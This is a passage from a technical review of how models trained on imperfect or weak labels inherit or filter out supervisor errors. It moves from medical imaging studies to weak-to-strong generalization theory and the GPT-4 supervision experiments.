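Squires and colleagues also trained a separate model for each of 13 readers. Each had much less data than the model trained on everyone's individual scores, but their typical error in predicting their own readers' scores averaged 9.6 points, compared with 11.6 for the model trained on everyone. When two readers tended to score the same images differently, their models differed in the same way. A model trained on one reader therefore learned that reader's tendency to score high or low, which would partly cancel out in a pooled training set.

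### Neurons that the labelers left blank

One test of whether a model can recognize things its labelers missed uses the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, all named by biologists. To tell the neurons apart under a microscope, researchers breed worms whose neurons glow in different colors. A trained person then needs three to five hours to name the neurons in one worm's head, and usually can't identify them all.

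In *Deep neural networks to register and annotate cells*, Atanas, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a network on 81 images that a panel of people had labeled. In 11 new animals, the network confidently named an average of 119 neurons per animal, compared with 83 for the human labelers.

To check the extra labels, the researchers asked different people to label a random selection of the neurons again.

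| How the original labelers had handled the neuron | Network's agreement with the new labelers |
|---|---|
| Left it blank | 88% |
| Labeled it with low confidence | 86.1% |
| Labeled it with high confidence | 92.1% |

The new labelers agreed with the original high-confidence labels 92.3% of the time, with no statistically significant difference from the network. The network therefore seems about as reliable as a second person at naming neurons that the original labelers could not identify.

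But the new labelers were confident about only 20.9% of the neurons that the network had labeled confidently and the original labelers had not. The percentages above cover only those neurons, which were probably the easiest to label. The new labelers also used the same images as the original labelers, so if both groups confuse the same two neurons, the network's mistake would count as correct.

The researchers probably helped the network by giving almost no weight during training to neurons that the labelers had been unable to identify. The network was not penalized for naming these neurons, so it could learn to recognize them from animals in which someone had identified them. An overlooked nodule on an X-ray, by contrast, is normally labeled "no nodule".

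When Atanas and colleagues weighted every pixel equally, the network produced far fewer confident labels. This is only indirect evidence about the blanks, because the change also removed the extra weight on rarely labeled neurons and the low weight on the background.

Medical organizers could copy part of this approach by letting readers answer "can't tell" and excluding those images from training. That would help with findings that readers are unsure about, but not with nodules they never notice.

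The people on the panel also differed in which neurons they knew well. The simulated experts in the work by Abreu and colleagues differed in a similar way, and wrote mostly about what they knew. Such differences give a model an advantage even without a vote.

The network still had consistent errors of its own. Half of its mistakes, measured against confident human labels, were of two types: mistaking granules in the gut for a neuron called RMG, and confusing the upper and lower subtypes of two other kinds of neuron. It also tended to be unsure about the same kinds of neurons that people were unsure about. Atanas and colleagues conclude that the main limit on the network is the accuracy and confidence of its human labelers.

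### Labels made from better images

Labelers who see a better image than the model does can teach it to find things that people usually miss on the poorer one. Gordaliza and colleagues had their neurologist mark lesions separately on an established type of MRI image and on two versions of a newer type. The newer type suppresses the signal from surrounding tissue and fluid and reveals more lesions in the cortex. The researchers then trained two models that saw only the established type, one using the marks made on that type and the other using the combined marks from all the images.

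The researchers tested both models on 41 patients at another hospital, where a different neurologist had marked the lesions using only the established type of image. The model trained on the combined marks had a median F1 of 0.62, and the other model had 0.38. The established images must therefore have shown signs of lesions that the first neurologist tended to miss in those images. The extra marks turned some of these lesions from negative training examples into positive ones.

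The worm researchers found something similar when they gave a network only one of the colors. People find it nearly impossible to name the neurons from that color alone, but the labels came from people who had seen all the colors. The network labeled 94 neurons per animal with high confidence, and 94.8% of those labels matched the ones people were confident in.

### Real outlines that vary with the image

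Zhu and Xu found that conflicts among coronary artery outlines were more common where a vessel ran obliquely through the scan. They attribute this to annotation software that shows the scan one slice at a time. Annotators using such software could plausibly all make the same mistake on an oblique vessel, but one set of outlines per scan isn't enough to tell whether they did.

Zhu and Xu also trained a network that gave less weight to suspicious outlines. Its Dice score measured along the vessels rose from 0.801 to 0.815, while its ordinary Dice score barely changed, from 0.812 to 0.814. The test outlines came from the same collection as the training outlines, so the improvement shows that the network came closer to the usual way of outlining a vessel, which might be too narrow or too wide.

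### Knee pain that the severity grade leaves out

Radiologists grade osteoarthritis of the knee from 0 to 4 on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which doctors developed decades ago in white British populations. Black patients in the United States report much more knee pain than other patients with the same grade. The additional pain may come from causes outside the knee, such as stress, or the grade may leave out something visible in the knee.

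To test this, researchers used X-rays from 4,172 Americans who had osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it. They trained a network to predict how much knee pain each patient reported. The network was also trained to predict the radiologists' grades and other recorded features, but its main target was the patient's pain score. In 1,295 patients kept out of training, the researchers compared how much of the difference in pain between groups disappeared when they adjusted for the radiologists' grade and when they adjusted for the network's prediction.

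| Difference in reported pain | Explained by the radiologists' grade | Explained by the network's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Between Black and other patients | 9% | 43% |
| Between lower and higher incomes | 16% | 32% |
| Between patients without and with a college degree | 8% | 30% |

Black patients' pain was 10.6 points worse on a 100-point scale. The gap was still 9.7 points among patients with the same grade, but it was 6.1 points among those with the same prediction from the network.

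If the grading scale leaves something out, the radiologists' grades share that error even when everyone applies the scale perfectly, so a model trained on the grades would probably inherit it. When the researchers trained the same type of network to predict the grade, its predictions accounted for 87% of the variation in grades, so it mostly reproduced the radiologists' grades.

The researchers checked several simpler explanations for the network's advantage. Grouping its predictions into five levels, to match the grade's five, hardly changed the results. The grade and 18 other features that radiologists had recorded accounted for only 73% of the variation in the predictions, and adjusting for them did not weaken the relationship between the predictions and pain. The network also predicted pain better than the grade did within each racial group, so recognizing a patient's race could not alone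 explain its advantage.

The choice of patients in the training data also mattered. A network trained without any Black patients still explained 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the grade did. Networks trained on equally large sets that included Black patients explained 4.9 times as much on average.

Reported pain is also an imperfect label because it depends on much more than the knee. The network explained only 16% of its variation between patients, compared with 10% for the grade. The researchers could not determine which features of the X-rays the network was using. If some harmless feature is more common in patients whose pain has other causes, the network could have learned to associate that feature with pain. The X-rays contain information about pain that the grade leaves out, but that doesn't mean knee damage causes 43% of the racial gap.

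These differences could affect treatment. The researchers simulated a rule under which patients with severe pain and severe osteoarthritis are considered for knee replacement. Measuring osteoarthritis severity with the network instead of the grade doubled the share of Black patients' knees that qualified, from 11% to 22%.

### Missed disease in chest X-ray models

Doctors underdiagnose some groups of patients more than others, and a model trained on their reports could learn to do the same. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained models on three public collections totaling 707,626 chest X-rays. They measured underdiagnosis as the share of patients with a disease label whom the model classified as "no finding".

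In the largest collection, this share was higher for women, patients under 20, Black patients, Hispanic patients and patients with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. It was often even higher for patients who belonged to two of these groups. In the smallest collection, underdiagnosis was instead more common among men and patients over 80, but some groups contained very few patients.

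Groups with more underdiagnosis generally had less overdiagnosis, meaning that the model found disease in a smaller share of the patients labeled healthy. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argue that unreliable labels alone would have raised both rates. They think the differences probably come from the data, because the labels are taken from clinical records and may already contain doctors' bias. The programs that extracted the labels from radiologists' written reports could be another source of the differences.

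Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) object in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* that the test can't show this, because the researchers had split each collection at random, so the test labels contain the same bias as the training labels. For example, suppose a group has 100 sick and 100 healthy patients, and radiologists record "no finding" for 30 of the sick patients, all with the same recognizable kind of disease.

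| | Measured underdiagnosis | Measured overdiagnosis | Sick patients actually missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that copies the radiologists | 0 of 70 | 0 of 130 | 30 of 100 |
| Model that is always right | 0 of 70 | 30 of 130 | 0 of 100 |

The biased model looks perfect, and the unbiased one appears to perform worse on this group than on others. Neither model would produce the pattern Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found, which was more measured underdiagnosis and less overdiagnosis.

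Biased labels could still produce that pattern if the radiologists' misses were scattered across all kinds of disease in the group. The model would then become less confident about disease in the whole group, as happened with the Fujifilm mammograms in the experiment by Stanley and colleagues. More sick patients would fall below the cutoff. The higher miss rate would show up even when measured with the biased test labels, because the patients correctly labeled as sick would be a random sample of all the sick patients.

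But the same pattern can arise without any labeling errors if disease is more common in some groups than in others. In one of the collections, 9% of Black women over 40 had the label "no finding", compared with 21% of those under 40. A model that learns this difference will lean toward "no finding" for younger women. With a single cutoff for everyone, it will miss more disease and raise fewer false alarms in younger women than in older women.

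The cause matters because the remedies differ. Bernhardt and colleagues point out that developers can correct for differences in how common a disease is by adjusting cutoffs or reweighting the training data. But if radiologists have systematically mislabeled one group, relabeling the images is the most effective remedy and perhaps the only one. Bernhardt and colleagues also note that the labels contain many ordinary errors. When other researchers compared one labeling program with radiologists' annotations, its F1 for "no finding" was only 0.76.

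Mukherjee, Shen and Liu (2022), in *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias*, raise a related objection about other differences between the groups. *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) identifies one such difference in how the X-rays were taken, and reports that lessening its influence reduces underdiagnosis bias, which suggests that biased labels are not the only cause.

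Researchers have since found similar gaps in a model that learns from both images and text. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports that the model's underdiagnosis rates for women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40 differed by around 20 percentage points. The gaps are therefore well supported, but it is not known how much of them the models inherited from radiologists. Measuring that would require diagnoses for patients in each group from a source other than the original reports.

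## The theory of which supervisor errors a stronger model inherits

A model trained on many people's labels can be more accurate than those people because their individual errors cancel. A single weak model used as a supervisor makes the same mistake every time it processes the same image, so all of its error is shared and none of it cancels. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) point out in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that such labels are wrong on particular images rather than corrupted by a random process.

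A student with unlimited labeled images and enough capacity to represent any pattern would copy this supervisor exactly, mistakes included. But students sometimes become more accurate than the weaker model that labeled their data, which researchers call weak-to-strong generalization. When this happens, the student must have failed to fit some of the supervisor's errors, either because it can't represent them or because training ended before it learned them. Those errors must also outweigh anything correct that the student failed to learn.

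### Splitting the supervisor's error

The mathematics is simplest for squared error. The supervisor's label for image x is f(x) + e(x), where f(x) is the truth and e(x) is the supervisor's error. Suppose the student computes a weighted sum of features it can extract from the image, such as a spot's size and brightness, and training adjusts only the weights.

For any target h, let Ph be the closest the student can come to it, and let Qh = h − Ph be the remainder. The average product of Qh and any possible output of the student is zero. Otherwise, the student could get closer to h by adding a little of that output. If ‖h‖² stands for the average of h(x)² over all images, it follows that

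‖h‖² = ‖Ph‖² + ‖Qh‖²

A student trained on correct labels learns Pf. Its error is A = ‖Qf‖², the part of the truth it can't represent. A student trained on the supervisor's labels learns Pf + Pe instead, which differs from the truth by Pe − Qf. The average product of these two terms is zero, so their squares add:

Student's error = A + ‖Pe‖²

Supervisor's error = ‖Pe‖² + ‖Qe‖²

Gain = ‖Qe‖² − A

The student inherits every error it can represent and filters out the rest. In exchange, it pays A for its own limitations.

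Li and Cai use these formulas to construct two cases in which the supervisor's error is the same but the student's outcomes are opposite. A is 2 in both cases. They average over two supervisors in each case, but a single supervisor gives the same numbers.

| | ‖Pe‖² (inherited) | ‖Qe‖² (filtered out) | Supervisor's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly errors the student can't represent | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
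| Mostly errors the student can represent | 4 | 1 | 5 | 6 |

Researchers often express the gain as performance gap recovered (PGR). The gap is the difference in performance between the supervisor and the same student trained on correct labels, and PGR is the share of it that the weakly supervised student closes. Here the gap is 5 − 2 = 3. The PGR is ⅔ in the first row and −⅓ in the second, where the student ends up worse than its supervisor.

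A more accurate supervisor can therefore be a worse teacher. A supervisor with an error of only 4, all of which the student can represent, would also give a student error of 6. In a simulation by Li and Cai, the rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when errors were spread evenly in all directions and 0.34 when the errors had more structure. They built the simulation to show this effect, so it isn't evidence of how large the effect is in practice.

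The formulas also assume that the student fits its labels as closely as it can. Many training methods instead pull a model's outputs toward zero to prevent overfitting. Li and Cai give the example of a student that always outputs half the value of its label. If the true value is 1 and the supervisor's label is 2, the student outputs 1, which is correct. With a correct label, it would have output ½. Such a student can do better with wrong labels than with correct ones because the supervisor's overestimate can cancel the student's own bias.

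### Where readers' errors fall

The same split explains why a model trained on single-reader labels loses most of its readers' noise but keeps much of their shared error. Suppose each of N images has one label, and the noise in each label is independent with variance v. The student has k weights to adjust. The N errors point in a random direction in a space of N dimensions, and the student can follow only k of those dimensions, so on average it keeps a share k/N of the noise:

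‖Pe‖² ≈ kv/N

For a nodule that readers miss 20% of the time, the variance v is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. With 100 weights and 10,000 images, the student inherits 1% of that variance, or 0.0016, and filters out the rest. Ordinary averaging gives the same reduction. If each weight stood for one kind of image, there would be 100 labels of each kind, and averaging them would divide the variance by 100.

The formula also shows that averaging can fail when a student has as many weights as images, because the student can then fit all the noise unless regularization or early stopping prevents it.

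Shared error doesn't shrink as N grows. How much of it the student inherits depends on whether the student can recognize the affected images. In the mammogram experiment by Stanley and colleagues, 30% of the patients with moderately dense tissue in one group got the wrong label. If that group is a third of all such patients, the average label error is −0.3 in the group and 0 elsewhere, and its mean square is 0.03.

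If the group is a random third of the images, nothing in the images distinguishes it, so the student can learn only the overall average of −0.1. It inherits 0.01 and filters out 0.02. If the group is recognizable, for example because its images all come from one manufacturer's machines, the student can represent the whole error and inherits all 0.03.

The student filters out most of an individual reader's bias if organizers assign images to readers at random, but it can learn that bias if one reader labels all the images from a scanner it can recognize.

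A weak model's errors always depend on the image, so in principle some student could represent all of them. But if they depend on it in a very irregular way, such as through tiny differences in scattered pixels, a particular student may be unable to learn the pattern, and the errors then act much like noise for that student.

### Disagreement as a measure of the gain

If the student can represent the truth, A is zero and the gain is simply ‖Qe‖². That is also how far the trained student's outputs are from the labels it was trained on. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, call this distance the misfit and prove a more general version of the result:

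Student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

The theorem applies to squared error when the student's possible outputs form a convex set, meaning that any mixture of two possible outputs is also possible. The set is convex if training adjusts only the last layer of a network.

The proof is geometric. Training moves the student to the point in the set closest to the supervisor, and the truth is also in the set. If the angle at the student between the supervisor and the truth were less than 90 degrees, a small step toward the truth would bring the student closer to the supervisor, so the student would not have been at the closest point. The angle is therefore at least 90 degrees. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance from the supervisor to the truth is then at least the sum of the squared distances from the student to each of them.

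The result is attractive because measuring the misfit requires no correct labels. In experiments on artificial and real data, Charikar and colleagues found that the gain was close to the misfit. They also prove a version for students that can only approximate the truth and have limited labels, with added error terms that shrink as the approximation improves and the number of labels grows.

Those terms can be large. In the examples by Li and Cai, where A is 2, the misfit also includes the part of the truth that the student can't represent. For the student that gains 2, the misfit is 11.7 if the unrepresented parts of the truth and of the supervisor's error have the same sign, and 0.34 if they have opposite signs. For the student that ends up worse than its supervisor, the misfit can be 5.8. A student may disagree with its supervisor because it has filtered out mistakes or because it is bad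 at the task, and we can't tell which from the size of the disagreement.

Classifiers usually train with cross-entropy rather than squared error. In *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025) extend the result to cross-entropy and many other penalties. They also study students that mix the outputs of several strong models, because the set of outputs a real classifier can produce is often not convex. Mixing adds an error term that vanishes as the number of models grows.

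*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) requires neither a convex set nor a student that can represent the truth. It treats the supervisor as one of many that training on different samples could have produced, and averages the student's and supervisor's errors over these possibilities. The gain is at least the average misfit minus a term that is zero when the student's output equals the average output of all the supervisors that could have produced that student.

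A supervisor makes some mistakes only because of the particular examples it was trained on, and a supervisor trained on other examples would make different ones. A student that comes close to the average of these possible supervisors loses such mistakes, just as a model trained on many readers' labels loses each reader's individual biases. The student keeps any mistake that the supervisor would make whichever examples it was trained on.

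For one kind of linear regression with a penalty on large weights, Xu and colleagues prove that a large enough student approaches this average. They also suggest averaging several supervisors as a practical substitute. Their theorem is about averages over many rounds of training, so it doesn't guarantee that a particular student will beat its supervisor.

### Mistakes among correctly labeled neighbors

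Lang and colleagues' theory covers classification and relies on similarity between images. Suppose a weak model labels 900 nodules correctly and 100 incorrectly, and each mislabeled nodule looks like a different five of the correctly labeled ones. A student that gives the same answer to images that look alike can copy all 100 mistakes only by getting 500 correctly labeled nodules wrong, so it matches more of its training labels if it ignores the mistakes.

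Lang and colleagues call this property expansion. Let B be the set of wrongly labeled images in a class, A' the set of correctly labeled ones, and N(U) all the neighbors of a group of images U. Expansion requires that, for every group U that makes up more than a share q of B,

P(N(U) | A') > c × P(U | B)

Here P(U | B) is the share of B that belongs to U, P(N(U) | A') is the share of A' that neighbors U, and c is a positive number. In the example, the neighbors of all 100 mistakes make up 500/900 of the correctly labeled nodules, so the condition holds for any c below about 0.56, provided no two mistakes share a neighbor.

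The condition fails for a typical shared miss. If the supervisor misses every nodule behind a rib, the images most similar to one with a missed nodule also show missed nodules, so the student can copy the mistake on all of them without contradicting any correct label. Lang and colleagues assume that the supervisor is wrong on less than half of the images it labels in each class, but that alone would not rule this case out, because nodules behind ribs may be a small part of the class.

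The student also has to tend to give similar images the same answer. Earlier theories of this type required it to give the same answer to every neighbor of an image, which real networks rarely do. Lang and colleagues require this only for most neighbors on average.

They illustrate the student's role with rules like those for classifying film reviews, where a text containing "incredible" is positive and one containing "horrible" is negative. A student that counts words can reproduce these rules by putting all its weight on those two words. It then fits its labels perfectly but does no better than the rules, and it is useless on texts that contain neither word. A student built on a language model's summary of each text improves on the rules and does reasonably well on texts they don't cover.

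Researchers can in principle check for expansion in a limited set of data. Lang and colleagues found some evidence of it in real texts, though they call their experiments limited in scope. A stronger student may notice differences between images that a weaker one would treat as alike. Each image then has fewer neighbors that the student must label the same way, which makes it easier for the student to copy the supervisor's mistakes.

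### Early correction and later damage

Even a student that can represent all of the supervisor's errors may learn the truth before it learns those errors. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) studies a case in which each example contains an easy signal, a hard signal or both, along with random noise. The weak supervisor is a linear network that can use only the easy signals, while the student is a small nonlinear network that can use both kinds.

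As a medical analogy, suppose some tumors are bright, some have spiky edges and some have both features. The supervisor recognizes only brightness, so it labels bright, spiky tumors correctly but guesses on spiky tumors that aren't bright. Because the student sees spiky edges paired with correct labels on the bright tumors, it can learn to recognize spiky tumors that aren't bright.

In a simulation, 40% of the examples had only easy signals, 30% had only hard ones and 30% had both. The supervisor was right 85.1% of the time, as one would expect if it guessed on the examples with only hard signals. It correctly labeled nearly all the examples with both signals and half of those with only hard signals, so about 75% of the examples containing a hard signal had the right label, a majority, as with human readers.

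What happened next depended on how many examples the supervisor had labeled.

| Labeled examples | Result for the student |
|---|---|
| 75 | Memorized its labels and stayed close to the supervisor's accuracy |
| 2,000 | Fitted all its labels but still surpassed the supervisor |
| 20,000 | Became almost perfectly accurate early on, then got worse with further training |

Oh and colleagues prove that, with abundant data, the student at some point early in training answers every training example correctly, including those the supervisor mislabeled. They observed the student's later decline in experiments but have not proved it. Their explanation is that correctly labeled examples influence training less and less once the student fits them, while mislabeled ones still produce large penalties. The mislabeled examples therefore come to dominate training, and the student begins to unlearn the hard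 signals.

A test with real images gave weaker support. Oh and colleagues joined pairs of handwritten digits that were both even or both odd, dimmed the digits 4 through 9, and surrounded each digit with noise. The networks had to tell the even pairs from the odd ones. With 500 labeled pairs, the student was 1.4 percentage points less accurate than its supervisor. It was 2.4 points more accurate with 1,000 pairs, but only 0.7 points more accurate with 2,500. The rise and fall fit the theory, but the student's accuracy varied by 1 to 4 points between runs, with only five runs for each size.

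Limiting the number of labels can help even when the student is no more capable than its supervisor. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) analyzes a linear student of the same type as its supervisor, trained until it fits all its labels. Training on m labeled examples can change the student's weights in only m directions, so with fewer examples than weights, the student cannot reproduce the supervisor exactly. Once it has as many independent examples as weights, it copies the supervisor completely.

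### Blind spots in the supervisor

A student can more easily filter out an error the supervisor adds to the truth than restore something the supervisor leaves out. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves this for linear regression. If the supervisor can't represent some part of the truth that the student could have learned, the student's error stays higher than it would be with correct labels, even with infinitely many examples.

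For example, let u, v and w be independent features that are equally likely to be +1 or −1, and let the truth be 2u + v + w. The supervisor can use only u, and the student can use u and v. The supervisor's best label for each image is 2u, which has an error of 1 + 1 = 2. The student also learns 2u, because v is independent of the labels. With correct labels, it would have learned 2u + v, which has an error of 1. Being able to use v therefore doesn't reduce the student's error, and the PGR is zero.

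The student in Oh and colleagues' study learned hard signals that its supervisor couldn't use because those signals often occurred alongside easy ones, so the student saw them with correct labels. In the example with u, v and w, however, the feature v varies independently of everything the supervisor can use, so the labels contain no information about it. This makes v the equivalent of what we earlier called a complete shared miss among readers.

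Wu and colleagues are more optimistic about errors that come from the supervisor's limited training data. A supervisor trained on few examples gives small random weights to many features irrelevant to the task. The student inherits these errors in full for features it learns thoroughly, but only a small fraction of them for features it has barely begun to learn. If the task depends on a few features that the student learns first, the student can learn those and stop before it picks up most of the supervisor's noise.

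With enough labeled examples, a student of this kind beats its supervisor on average. If training also stops at the best moment, the PGR approaches 1 as the supervisor's own training set grows. But this guarantee assumes that both models can fully represent the task, which rules out blind spots.

There is also a limit to how much of the supervisor's error the student can remove. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) studies two-layer networks whose first layer stays at random settings while training adjusts the second. The student is stronger only because its network is wider. For one class of smooth targets, the student's error shrinks as the square of the supervisor's error. Ignoring constant factors, a supervisor error of 0.1 would give a student error of about 0.01, and 0.01 would give about 0.0001.

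This is the best possible rate for such students, because it matches a general lower bound that Medvedev and colleagues proved in 2025. The student's error can therefore approach zero only if the supervisor's does too. Oliveira and Paquette find that the improvement can shrink or disappear with other targets or a different amount of training.

### When the student trains on a different mix of images

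A student can also fall behind its supervisor when both can represent the task. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) studies tasks in which an irrelevant feature usually accompanies the right answer. In photographs, for example, cows tend to stand in pastures and camels in deserts, and pictures with the opposite background form a minority. The supervisor trains on correctly labeled data, then labels a new set for the student, in which the share of minority examples may differ.

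If the shares are equal, the student always surpasses the supervisor once it has enough labels. If they differ, the student can do worse than the supervisor no matter how many labels it has. When the two models represent the background in unrelated ways, the student's additional error is proportional to the squared difference between the shares.

Suppose 40% of the supervisor's training data belong to the minority group, the two groups are equally common in testing, and their centers are five standard deviations apart in the supervisor's single background feature. The errors below are in the units of the formula by Liu and colleagues.

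| Minority share in the student's data | Supervisor's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2 + 0.1² × 25 = 2.25 | 1 |
| 10% | 2.25 | 1 + 0.3² × 25 = 3.25 |

This happens because the supervisor's answers depend slightly on the background, and its errors are smallest near the mix of backgrounds it was trained on. A student that doesn't represent the background in the same way can learn only the supervisor's average answer over the images the student trains on. If those images have a different mix of backgrounds, that average is inaccurate, and the student applies it to every image, whatever its background.

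Liu and colleagues found the same pattern in four collections of photographs. Raising the minority share in the student's data increased the gain when the supervisor had trained on balanced data, but reduced it when the supervisor had trained on very unbalanced data. A hospital that collects a more balanced set of images for the student may therefore reduce the gain if a model trained on an unbalanced set supplies the labels.

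They recovered some of the loss by retraining the student on the examples it was most confident about, with a penalty that limits the influence of wrong labels. This raised average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons, with average gains of 4% to 12% depending on the collection. The method doesn't require knowing which images belong to the minority.

### A textbook full of typos

A stronger model learning from a weaker supervisor's labels is like someone who knows the language well studying from a textbook full of typos. Most typos produce misspelled words or broken sentences. The reader can't predict them and learns roughly what a corrected edition would have taught. These typos are like errors that the student model can't represent. But if a typo changes a dose of 5 milligrams to 50, the sentence still makes sense, and the reader learns the wrong dose.

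A sufficiently capable reader with enough books from the same careless printer might learn to predict the misspellings along with the correct text. If the task were to reproduce the books as accurately as possible, that reader would reproduce the misspellings too. Similarly, a very strong student trained on a very large number of weak labels might learn to reproduce its supervisor's errors.

The formula for squared error shows how this can happen. Suppose the true risk score of a nodule is 3a + 2b + c, where a, b and c are independent features describing its size, density and edges, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. A fourth feature, d, records which of two scanners took the image and does not affect the risk. The supervisor labels each nodule 3a + 3b + c + 2d. It gives density too much weight and wrongly takes the scanner into account, so its error is 1 + 4 = 5.

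| Features the student can use | Error with correct labels (A) | Inherited error (‖Pe‖²) | Error with weak labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| a and b | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| a, b and c | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| a, b, c and d | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Making the student more capable improves its accuracy at first because it can represent more of the truth. Once it can represent everything relevant, additional abilities can only help it copy the supervisor's remaining mistakes. The most capable student in the table is exactly as inaccurate as its supervisor, although it would have made no errors if trained on correct labels.

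A larger model isn't always closer to copying its supervisor. A stronger model may still lack the capacity to reproduce a weaker one exactly, just as a computer needs far more power than an old games console to imitate all of the console's quirks. Earlier training also matters, because a student that has learned from large amounts of good data may learn the correct pattern much more easily than the supervisor's peculiar mistakes. That advantage would shrink if the student's earlier training data already contained many of the weak model's outputs.

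The theories also differ on the effect of student size because they assume different training. In the regression example by Xu and colleagues, a larger student does better, but a penalty on large weights limits how closely it can fit its labels. The student in the table has no such penalty and trains until it fits its labels as well as it can.

One possible remedy is to limit how much the supervisor's labels can influence the student. The total influence of all the labels must stay below a fixed limit, for example by giving each additional label much less weight than the one before. Halving the weight of every label would only delay the copying of errors, because twice as many labels would have the same effect. Stopping training early limits the labels' influence in a similar way. A limit that is too strict also prevents the student from learning the task, and finding a good one usually requires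 some correct labels.

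## Experiments with weak models as supervisors

Developers train chatbots partly on people's judgments of their answers, and those judgments become less reliable as the models come to know more than the people judging them. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI proposed studying this problem by substituting a small language model for the person and a much larger one for the more capable AI. Most later work on weak supervisors follows their design.

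### Small models supervising GPT-4

In each experiment, the researchers train a small model, the supervisor, on correct labels for half of a data set, and it then labels the other half. They train a large model, the strong student, on the supervisor's labels. They also train another copy of the large model on correct labels to see what the student could have achieved. If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 70% and the copy trained on correct labels 80%, the student has closed half the gap between the other two, so the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 50%.

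The models came from the GPT-4 family, and initial training of the largest took about ten million times as much computing power as that of the smallest. Burns and colleagues tested them on three kinds of task. The first was a set of yes-or-no questions made from 22 language data sets, on subjects such as science, ethics and the mood of a text. The second was chess puzzles, where the model finds the best move, and the third was reward modeling, where it predicts which of two chatbot answers a person preferred.

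| Task | PGR with ordinary training |
|---|---|
| Language questions | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, sometimes above 40% when the two models were closer in size |
| Reward modeling | Usually about 10%, almost never above 20% |

Students outperformed their supervisors in nearly every setting, but the weak labels didn't always help. In chess, some students with much weaker supervisors did worse after training on the labels than before.

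The poor result for reward modeling matters most in practice, because developers use reward models to train chatbots. The "correct" labels in this task are people's opinions, so a model with a PGR of 100% would match one trained directly on human preferences, including any errors that most people share.

The language results may be too optimistic. The students had already been trained on a huge amount of human writing, which probably included questions like those in the tests, so they may have learned the answers from better sources than their supervisor. Burns and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment with photographs. The supervisor was AlexNet, an older image classifier that was right 56.6% of the time, and the students were two networks already trained on unlabeled images.

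| Student | Trained on AlexNet's labels | Trained on correct labels | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller gap | 60.7% | 63.7% | 58% |
| Larger gap | 64.2% | 74.9% | 42% |

Earlier exposure to the answers therefore can't be the whole explanation for the students' gains.

### Mistakes the students copied

The students still learned many of their supervisors' mistakes. In many cases, a student agreed with its supervisor noticeably more often than the supervisor was right. If a supervisor is right on 70 of 100 questions and the student gives the same answer on 80, at most 70 of those shared answers can be correct. The student must therefore have copied at least 10 of the supervisor's 30 mistakes.

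In reward modeling, when the gap between supervisor and student was large, the student's accuracy often rose at first and then fell before it had seen every training example once. The student must have been learning patterns in the supervisor's mistakes that carried over to new examples, because it had not seen any label twice and so couldn't have been memorizing them individually. The student in Oh and colleagues' simulation also improved early and declined later.

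Stopping training at the best moment would have raised the PGR by about 5 percentage points in reward modeling and 15 in the language tasks, but finding that moment requires correct labels. In the language tasks, stopping when the student best matched held-out weak labels achieved only about a third of the possible gain.

Larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller students did, even though they had more capacity to learn them. Burns and colleagues suggest that a smaller model's errors may be hard for a pretrained model to fit from a limited number of labels. If so, larger students' advantage could shrink with more labels or more predictable errors.

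### Letting the student trust its own answers

To reduce copying, Burns and colleagues trained students on a mixture of the supervisor's label and the student's own current answer:

target = (1 − α) × supervisor's label + α × student's answer

The supervisor's label is a confidence between 0 and 1, and the student's answer is rounded to 0 or 1. The weight α starts at zero and rises over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. The researchers call the added term an auxiliary confidence loss because it rewards confident answers from the student, even when they disagree with the supervisor.

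Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a confidence of 0.9 and a large student currently answers "no". With α at 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.225, so training pushes the student further toward "no". This keeps the student from learning the supervisor's mistake if the correct answer is "no", but reinforces the student's own error if it is "yes". Once α is above 0.5, no label can outweigh the student's answer on that question, although labels on similar questions can still change it.

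The method therefore helps if the student is usually right when it disagrees with its supervisor. For yes-or-no questions, this is the same as the student being more accurate overall, because exactly one of them is right in each disagreement. The results fit this. The method raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and the largest student, but it did slightly worse than ordinary training with smaller students, which had less of an advantage over their supervisors.

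An overall advantage can hide a weakness on one kind of question, where the method would entrench the student's errors. The method also can't correct a mistake that both models make, because the label then agrees with the student's answer. The brain-scan network of Yi and colleagues, which trained on a similar mixture, missed the smallest tumors in this way.

Rare findings would cause another difficulty. The method rounds the student's answers so that half of each batch counts as "yes", which suits the balanced data sets in these experiments. For unbalanced data, Burns and colleagues recommend estimating the share of "yes" answers from the supervisor's predictions. If the supervisor missed half of all tumors, that estimate would be too low, and the student would learn to mark too few.

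### Equal accuracy, different errors

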